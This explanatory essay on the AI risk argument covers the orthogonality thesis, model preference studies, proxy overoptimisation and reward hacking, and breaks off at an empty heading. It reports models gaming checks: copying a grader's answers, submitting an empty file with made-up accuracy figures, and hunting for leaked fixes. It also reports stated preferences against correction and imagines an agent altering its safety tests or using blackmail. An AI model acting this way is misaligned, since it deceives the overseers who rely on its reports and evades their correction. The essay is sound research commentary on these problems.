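The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that beliefs alone can't move people to act, because action also requires a desire. Someone who believes there is a glass of water on the table won't reach for it unless they are thirsty or want it for some other reason. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about what people value and still have no motivation to give it to them.

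Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides that motivation, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming the belief. It might even work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a fuller sense of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

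Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) because he thinks the literal version is false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals that are too complex to use, since an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't get much done.

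Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the rest would have to believe there is some goal that no efficient system could have. It would follow that a society that badly wanted to build a system with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one. The society couldn't pursue the goal efficiently itself either, since we can think of a whole society as a system with goals. He finds this last claim especially hard to reconcile with what we know about people.

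One could object that a society might pursue a strange goal only as a means to something else. If a powerful enemy threatened to destroy the world unless people made as many paperclips as possible, people would presumably become very good at making paperclips, but their final goal would be to survive. This objection matters less under Armstrong's informal definition, which counts something as an agent's goal if the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. That definition may be more useful for anyone worried about what a system will do.

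### Possible goals and likely goals

At most, these arguments show that a very intelligent system could have terrible goals, not how likely that is. Bostrom notes that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

Suppose there were a million possible goals and people could live with only ten of them. If developers in effect picked a goal at random, their chance of getting an acceptable one would be one in 100,000. But their training method might instead lead to one of the ten 99% of the time. The orthogonality thesis would be true in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which case we are in. A forecast has to be based on how developers train their systems.

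Armstrong draws a similarly modest conclusion for designers. They will use specific methods to aim at a small part of the space of possible goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't ensure acceptable goals.

Bostrom suggests two ways to predict a system's final goals. If its designers can give it a stable goal of their choice, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they make it by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Language models don't quite fit either description. Nobody writes a goal into their code, and they aren't copies of anyone, though they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

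In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That is plausible for a program with an explicit goal that its designers can write down, but much less so for a language model, which learns a great deal about human values from its training text. Training a language model to care only about sand would probably be quite hard.

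### Could reason supply the goals?

Unlike Hume, Immanuel Kant held that we can use reason to work out what to aim for as well as how to achieve it, and that a fully rational being would act morally. Under his best-known test, you should act only on principles that you could want everyone to follow. Someone who makes a promise they don't intend to keep fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe promises and making them would be pointless. On this view, immorality involves something like a contradiction, which a very intelligent machine should be good at noticing.

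Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them, can also argue that a system better than people at discovering mathematical truths might be better at discovering moral truths too. Chalmers points out that if intelligence goes with rationality and rationality with morality, an explosion of intelligence would also bring an explosion of morality. He sympathizes more with Hume, though he isn't certain.

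One can accept much of this and still accept the orthogonality thesis. Reason as Kant understood it may already include respect for others, and a machine could be superb at planning without having reason in that sense. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an intelligent system might lack a faculty needed for full understanding.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different criticism. They think the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would be out of human control is about general intelligence, which is what humans have, only more of it. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims when read this way, but then the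 claims can't be combined, because they are about different kinds of intelligence.

Müller and Cannon don't think it helps to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a system that exceeded people at virtually everything should be able to do this too. A system with only instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but it is hard to see how it would become dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go extremely well and knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could step back from the game in this way wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go is worthwhile.

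Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an intelligent system might well ask whether to change its goal, but would need some standard for judging the answer. Suppose a system whose only final goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and it will usually make more of them by keeping its present goal.

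Such a system could also understand the sentence "killing everyone is bad". But if it can only take "bad" to mean "leads to fewer paperclips", it will judge the sentence false whenever killing everyone makes no difference to the number of paperclips. More intelligence won't change that judgment, because an intelligent system is good at rejecting claims that are false by its own standards.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful system might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first system changed its goal, and promise a mountain of paperclips if it did. The first system would then adopt the new goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

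This reply works well for a system that judges everything by one clear final goal, but less well for one with many preferences that sometimes conflict. Someone who values both honesty and kindness can use each to question the other, and may end up with different priorities. Häggström sees this flexibility as a symptom of human confusion, and says it is debatable whether people have final goals at all. A language model trained on human writing may well be confused in the same way. If so, reflection could change its goals, but whether they improved would depend on the preferences it started with.

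The charge of ambiguity is also weaker if a system can be dangerous without having every human ability, because it may lack the ability to reason about ethics. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, but they don't count this as a risk from superintelligence.

A moral machine might still have goals that people can't live with. It might conclude, for example, that it ought to use the resources people now use to support a much larger number of happier beings. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Anyone relying on reason to make AI safe therefore has to show both that reason would make a system moral and that a moral system would let people live as they wish.

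### Machines that evolution did not shape

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen is more optimistic, and his reasons concern the systems we have. An organism has to keep taking in food and getting rid of waste, or it dies. Evolution eliminated those that did this badly, and the survivors inherited drives that helped them live and reproduce. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because many bitter things are poisonous. Competition for food and mates also gave many social animals a drive to dominate others.

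A language model has no such history. If the power fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back. Its developers and users select it for being useful, so Heylighen thinks it is more likely to flatter people than to compete with them.

Heylighen also argues that language models learn values along with facts. The plausibility of a text's continuation depends on the values of the people whose writing the model learned from. If someone asked a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it wouldn't suggest using people as raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

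Heylighen's third argument is that no system could judge every option by a single goal, because there are too many options. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible answers of 500 words, far more than any computer could compare. People and language models can cope because they use their values to pick out the few options worth considering. He thinks a system whose only goal was to make paperclips would lose this guidance.

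The third argument is the weakest. Heylighen himself estimates that a game of chess has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves, but programs whose only goal is to win beat all human players. They examine a tiny fraction of the possibilities and rely on shortcuts to choose which ones. AlphaGo Zero learned its shortcuts for Go by playing to win, without any human values. The real world is much messier than a board game, so a system would need much better shortcuts, but it isn't obvious that those shortcuts would have to include any concern for people.

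The argument from human writing is better, but it gets weaker as training moves away from imitation. Later stages of training often reward success at a task, so a model can become likely to produce a plan that no person would have written if that plan works. The text that models learn from also isn't as wholesome as Heylighen suggests, since it includes plenty of crime novels and histories of war. He accepts that models need further training to refuse harmful requests, and that users can sometimes get around that training.

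Digital systems have no evolved drives, but that rules out only some motives. A system that didn't care about its own survival could still try to stay switched on because that would help it achieve its other goals. A language model could also pick up a concern for itself from human writing, which is full of characters who want to live.

Heylighen's conclusion seems best treated as a claim about likelihood, because he gives good reasons to think that training on human text is unlikely to produce an intelligent paperclip maximiser but hasn't shown that one is impossible. He still worries that a system might harm other people while trying to help its user, for example by looking for material to blackmail a boss who is about to dismiss the user.

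### When new abilities bring new options

A system's behaviour can also get worse without any change in its final goals. A shop assistant who has never been alone with the till may be honest on principle or may never have had the chance to steal, and the manager can't tell which from the assistant's record.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to handle customer complaints and rewards it each time a complaint is marked as resolved. The system might end up with the goal of solving customers' problems or of getting complaints marked as resolved. The invented scores below, each out of 10, show how well different actions would achieve each goal.

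| Action | Solving the problem | Getting the complaint marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the customer | 0 | 0 |
| Send an apology | 2 | 3 |
| Offer a refund | 6 | 7 |
| Find and repair the fault | 9 | 9 |
| Alter the complaints database | 0 | 10 |

During training, the system doesn't know how to take the last of these actions. The other four rank in the same order under both goals, so the system will learn to repair the fault whichever goal it has. The company will see the same good behaviour in either case, so its rewards can't favour one goal over the other.

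Now suppose a more capable version of the system can work out how to alter the database. It will keep repairing faults if its goal is to solve problems, but it will alter the records if its goal is to get complaints marked as resolved. In the second case, its goal seemed to agree with the company's only because the earlier version had so few options.

The company could add the database to the training and penalise any system that tampered with it. But this works only for options that somebody has thought of, and a system much more capable than its developers is likely to find others. So we have reason to expect trouble even without assuming that goals are chosen at random. Even if training reliably produces goals that fit everything the developers tested, many different goals may fit equally well.

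Greater ability can also help a system whose goal is to do what people intend, because it will be better at working out what the company meant and will make fewer mistakes. But a system can understand an instruction perfectly without having the goal of following it. Better moral reasoning in models is therefore encouraging, but it is stronger evidence of what they know than of what they will do when they have new options.

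### Do models have stable preferences?

Language models may not have goals at all. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this by looking for consistent preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and had the models choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". To reduce the effect of wording and order, they repeated the questions with the options swapped and combined the answers.

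If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a holiday, it should prefer the parrot to the holiday. If it prefers the holiday, its preferences are circular. There are eight possible sets of preferences between three outcomes, and two of them are circular, so a model that chose at random would have circular preferences 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found a rate below 1% for the largest models.

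They then tried to describe each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. Since models don't always give the same answer, each score is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the higher-scoring outcome about 84% of the time. These scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

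Mazeika and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' longer answers to open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were also more opposed to their preferences changing, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, the more capable models generally disliked outcomes that would give them coercive power.

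More capable models also had more similar preferences, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. So ability and preferences seem to be related in practice, even if any combination is possible in principle. This supports Heylighen's view that models absorb values as they learn, but they evidently absorb some that their developers wouldn't have chosen.

There are several reasons not to read too much into these results. A model with no view about the relative value of lives in two countries still had to answer "A" or "B", and the method can turn a slight leaning into a dramatic ratio. To calculate the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form

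U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. On such a curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. If the curves for two countries have the same a, a difference of only 2.3a between their values of b becomes a ratio of ten to one.

Part of the trend with size may arise because larger models respond more reliably to the options they are given. A weak model that tends to answer "A" whatever the options are will look undecided once the researchers combine its answers from both orders. A better model that takes the options into account will seem to have firmer preferences, even if its preferences are no stronger. Larger models may also be better at imitating a consistent person.

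Finally, people don't always do what they tell a survey they would do, and the same may be true of models. Heylighen argues that a model's values can't be reduced to one utility function, because its answers imply different values in different contexts. A low rate of circular preferences on short questions doesn't rule this out. The evidence would be more convincing if the same scores predicted what a model did over several days of work in which its choices had real consequences.

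Preferences also seem to respond to training. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census data, and they report that this reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios that weren't part of the training. The result is good news for developers who know which preferences they want, but it can't show how the model would handle options nobody thought to test.

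### Do models fail in consistent ways?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' mistakes. A system that was pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time, whereas an unreliable one should go wrong in different ways. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

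Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software task. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were still more incoherent.

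Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and will be less likely to involve an AI consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

A model can have higher incoherence, meaning that a larger share of its error comes from variance, and still behave less erratically overall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.24 from bias and 0.16 from variance. A larger model has an error of 0.10, with 0.03 from bias and 0.07 from variance. The larger model's incoherence is 70%, compared with 40% for the small model, but it has less of both kinds of error.

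The measure can also miss a consistent goal, because it compares a model's results with the correct ones rather than with whatever the model was aiming at. For example, a coding agent could deliberately make one of ten tests fail on every run, choosing the test at random. Each test would fail 10% of the time, so the average error per test would be 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance. The measure would rate the agent 90% incoherent, even though it sabotaged every run. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't rule out a stable goal, though there is no sign that the models in the study did anything like this.

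These findings can be reconciled with those of Mazeika and colleagues. In their preference tests, models mostly answered with a single letter, and the researchers combined many answers. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers also makes errors more coherent. A model could therefore have fairly stable preferences on average but still lose track of them during a long task, much as models lose track of the balls in the cup game.

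If so, some of our protection today may come from unreliability, because a system has to stick to a harmful plan to carry it out. This protection is weak, since an erratic system can still do a lot of damage if it controls something important. It may also be temporary. The models in the study date from 2025, and developers have a strong commercial reason to build systems that can stay on course through weeks of work. If they succeed before they can reliably choose a system's goals, its remaining mistakes are more likely to be consistent.

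## Why would a small error in goals matter more in a stronger system?

The argument's fifth premise is that mismatched goals do little harm between equals but become dangerous when one side is far more capable. Part of the case for this premise applies to any person or machine working hard towards a target that leaves something out.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers usually can't measure exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, a video site that wants happy viewers might count the minutes they watch. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A school's exam results may be a good guide to its teaching until the government starts funding schools based on them. Teachers then have a reason to drill pupils on old exam papers.

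Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. Suppose people have 100 units of resources to divide between factories (x) and parks (y), and they value the result at √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. A system controls the division, but its developers reward it for x alone.

| Factories (x) | Parks (y) | Value to people | Loss compared with 50/50 |
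|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 | None |
| 60 | 40 | 14.07 | 0.5% |
| 80 | 20 | 13.42 | 5% |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 | 11% |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 29% |

A weak system that can move only ten units causes people a 0.5% loss, which they might never notice. A system with the same error in its goal but the power to move all fifty causes a 29% loss. The damage also grows faster than the power, since moving the last ten units does about 37 times as much harm as moving the first ten.

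The proxy can be useful at first. If people had started with 20 units of factories and 80 of parks, the system would have improved things until it reached 50/50, and then made them worse. Anyone who judged it by the first 30 units it shifted would have thought its goal was fine.

A stronger system might also increase the total. If it turned 100 units into 400 and spent them all on factories, the result would be worth 20, more than people could have achieved without it. But that holds only because people can manage without parks, which wouldn't be true if y stood for food or breathable air.

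### When an incomplete goal is bound to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) generalize this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but the system's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the system can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. They prove that if the system pursues its goal as far as possible, people's welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes and whatever method the system uses.

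The proof needs two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the goal must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns can meet the first condition, because growing gains in one attribute then can't make up for growing losses in another. In the example above, returns diminish but parks can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 29%.

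Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of the four can add up to no more than 100, so the best possible total is 20, with five of each. If the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the goal, because these are easier to measure, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the four, and each time the system eventually left people worse off than at the start.

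The result is about a system that pursues a fixed goal without limit, which suggests two remedies. The system could leave everything its goal doesn't mention as it is, though this is difficult when nobody has a full list of those things. Or people could keep updating the goal to include whatever they have come to care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the goal works if the system doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal.

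A large capability gap makes it harder to meet these conditions. If people checked a system once a day and it thought 1,000 times as fast as they do, it would have the equivalent of nearly three years to think between checks.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. To find out when this stops helping, they would have to ask people about an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI made the founding measurement of this overoptimisation in language models by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its judgments, optimised language models against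 the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored their answers.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights so that it tends to write high-scoring answers. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

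R is the gold score, with the original model's average set to zero. The constant α describes how quickly the score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. The distance d measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 0 for a single answer and about 2.4 for 1,000.

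The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β. It returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. Beyond that point, people would have done better not to optimise at all. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

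Losing all the gains through best-of-n would take a very large number of samples. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it began, because each training step starts where the last one ended. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gains fall to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which they peak.

Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score nearly four times the sponge's but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, so a single question follows the pattern much less closely than the average of many questions does.

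Gao and colleagues think the score falls mainly because the answers become unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may score an absurdly long answer very highly. Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If half the variation in proxy scores were ordinary bell-curve noise, choosing the highest score would partly mean choosing the luckiest error, and only half of any apparent improvement would be real, but the answers would still improve.

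A more capable model may not automatically do more damage. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. Both models' performance on the true goal peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. They tested only two sizes, but the harm seems to have come from the pressure on the proxy rather than from model size. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may break down for models that can.

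Later work broadly confirms the pattern. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained the proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when noise had changed a third of the labels.

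In the theory that Aouad and colleagues propose, the KL divergence that developers can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double it, they would have to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Both experiments use the gold model's scores as the truth, so they leave out any errors that human judges would add.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

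The gold score falls smoothly as d increases, but behaviour can also get worse suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks, but also by training them longer or giving them finer control or better observations.

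In one traffic simulation, agents controlled cars joining a motorway. The aim was short journeys, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the motorway. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars before they could merge.

Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other ten can travel at 25, and the average across all eleven rises to 22.7, even though the driver of the stopped car never gets home. Watching the smaller agents would have given no warning of this, much as the complaints system behaved well until it could alter the database.

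As the networks grew, the true outcome got worse for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of those cases. In most cases, though not in the motorway example, the proxy and the true objective were positively correlated, so a harmful proxy could have looked sound in a check of ordinary behaviour.

Two of the five failures are debatable. The larger insulin agents lowered the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had made cost the true objective. The larger COVID-19 agent kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low by acting early, which counted as a failure because early restrictions might be unpopular. Both kinds of agent did sacrifice what their goals left out, but many people would prefer the results.

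### Reward hacking in current models

Language models also engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how success is measured instead of doing the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that could be done honestly or by a shortcut. One task was to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model. It read the checking program, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

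| Model | Success rate | Hacking rate, standard tasks | Hacking rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Ability alone doesn't predict hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally successful, but only o3 hacked the standard tasks. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share their design and original training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero hacked more than twenty times as often. This suggests that reinforcement learning increases hacking but doesn't prove it, because the models' later training differed in other ways too.

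All 13 models hacked more on the harder versions, where a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12 but the shortcuts were the same. This matters for stronger systems because people will give them harder work. But much of the problem was easy to fix. When Thaman restricted access to files and made the checks stricter, the average hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in the success rate. As with the complaints database, though, developers can only close the shortcuts they know about.

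Results from newer models are mixed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in 21 games with deliberate loopholes, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best combinations of low hacking rates and high win rates. So hacking doesn't have to increase with ability. However, a model's behaviour with one kind of loophole didn't predict its behaviour with another.

*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) reports less encouraging results from testing coding models on difficult problems after trying to remove every leaked answer. Nearly all the models still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the published fix, then its deleted data, and then the whole file system. The test didn't include OpenAI's models.

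The rates in these tests depend heavily on which shortcuts are available, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, advises against pooling the rates and draws no general conclusion about whether larger models hack more.

### From cheating to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known reward hacking, such as copying an answer file, is harmless, but argue that this won't last. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective switches cut the power when a sensor reading gets too high. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a capable one could reduce outages by loosening those limits, then alter the simulator so that its code still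 passes, until the grid suffers a huge blackout.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information about people's wishes a fixed goal must contain to be safe. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the bound is

information ≥ D/p

Here p is the probability that a capable agent can bring about any given outcome, and D, in bits, grows as safe outcomes become rarer. A smaller p makes the bound larger because the goal has to specify more safe alternatives in case the first ones are out of reach. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and people want the agent to reach a safe one at least half the time. Then D is about 4 bits, and if p is one in a billion, the goal needs about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

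Developers train language models on far more text than that, so these invented figures wouldn't make a safe goal impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be vastly higher, because fully describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

The proof's weakest assumption is that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that people don't want a blackout in Paris can infer that they don't want one in Rome. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, but they still assume that knowing about one group reveals nothing about another. Their work explains how a capable system could turn a flawed goal into a disaster, but it doesn't show that language models, which learn general patterns in what people want, would do so.

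### Would stronger systems understand people better?

A model that can find a loophole may also be able to tell that people don't want it to use one. Gao and colleagues' results partly support this, because larger reward models had a smaller β. Halving β in the best-of-n formula doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Better proxies can therefore make up for stronger optimisation if they improve quickly enough.

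Making a reward model larger may not be enough to stop it from favoring bad answers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was good, and the other exploited a weakness in reward models. The models' average rates of choosing the good answer ranged from 68% to 84%, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. One model chose the good answer only 21% of the time when the other answer exploited a weakness by leaving out expressions of doubt.

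A model may take a shortcut even when it understands the task. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero described making up figures as a practical response to a lack of time. It is hard to tell from this whether the model misunderstood the task or understood it and took the shortcut anyway.

### Optimising less hard

If the harm comes from optimising a proxy too hard, developers could build systems that optimise less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would take the action it expected to make the most money. A quantiliser starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those of human traders, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and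 picks at random from the top fraction q.

This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the ordinary range. If one in a million of the traders' actions would cause a crash, a quantiliser that picked from the top 1% would cause a crash in at most one in 10,000 decisions. In the earlier example, if people always put between 40 and 60 units into factories, they would never lose more than 0.5% by using a quantiliser based on their choices, however capable it was.

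But the system also gives up much of the benefit of being more capable, because it can only do things people might already have done. A smaller q allows better results but gives less protection. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' law, that even a goal with very little information about people's wishes can be useful if the system optimises it gently enough.

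The protection also weakens with repetition. If each decision carries a one-in-10,000 risk, 1,000 independent decisions carry a combined risk of nearly 10%. Actions that are safe for one trader may also be unsafe when a million copies of a system take them at once. And a company whose quantiliser only trades as well as a good human has an obvious reason to lower q to seek better results.

### When the goal leaves nothing out

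An error may stay harmless if the goal includes everything important and only gets the proportions slightly wrong. Suppose the developers in the earlier example reward √x + 0.8√y instead of x alone. However powerful the system is, it will settle on about 61 units of factories and 39 of parks, which leaves people 0.6% worse off. Building more factories would lower its reward, because it would lose more from the parks than it gained from the factories. The weights still have to be roughly right. Counting parks at a tenth of their value would produce a 99/1 split and leave people 23% worse off.

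Pan and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. Four of their proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these led to worse outcomes as the networks grew. Another of the four, in the Atari game, caused harm when the agent trained for longer. The remaining five proxies measured the wrong thing or only part of the right thing, and four of them led to worse outcomes.

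A goal can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for something useful only as a means can lead to severe failure. Suppose a system earns 100 points for each house it builds, and its developers add one point for every day it holds planning permission. Building a house uses up the permission, and getting a new one takes 200 days. The system would average half a point a day by building and one point a day by keeping its permission forever. It would build the house for the 100 points if it could plan only a week ahead, but would never build anything if it could plan a year ahead.

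## Would a much stronger system still have reason to cooperate?

People with different goals cooperate all the time. A baker and a customer can trade bread for money without wanting the same things from life. An AI system with slightly or very wrong goals might similarly keep its agreements with people because it gained more that way. Whether it kept doing so would depend partly on what it could get without those agreements, which would change as the gap between its abilities and people's grew.

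### Different goals, similar means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. A system whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to win at chess could both use more computing power. Either would fail if someone switched it off too early, and would usually make less progress toward its present goal if someone gave it a new one. Omohundro therefore expected advanced systems to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them, so a system can have them without feeling anything like hunger or fear.

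Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals. If this is true, we could predict that a system would prefer to stay switched on even if we knew nothing about its final goals.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two exceptions: a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weak system that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal. Survival is only a means for these systems, so they give it up when something else serves their goals better.

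Instrumental convergence doesn't by itself imply conflict with people. A system that needs more computing power could earn the money to rent it, ask for it or steal it.

### When cooperation stops paying

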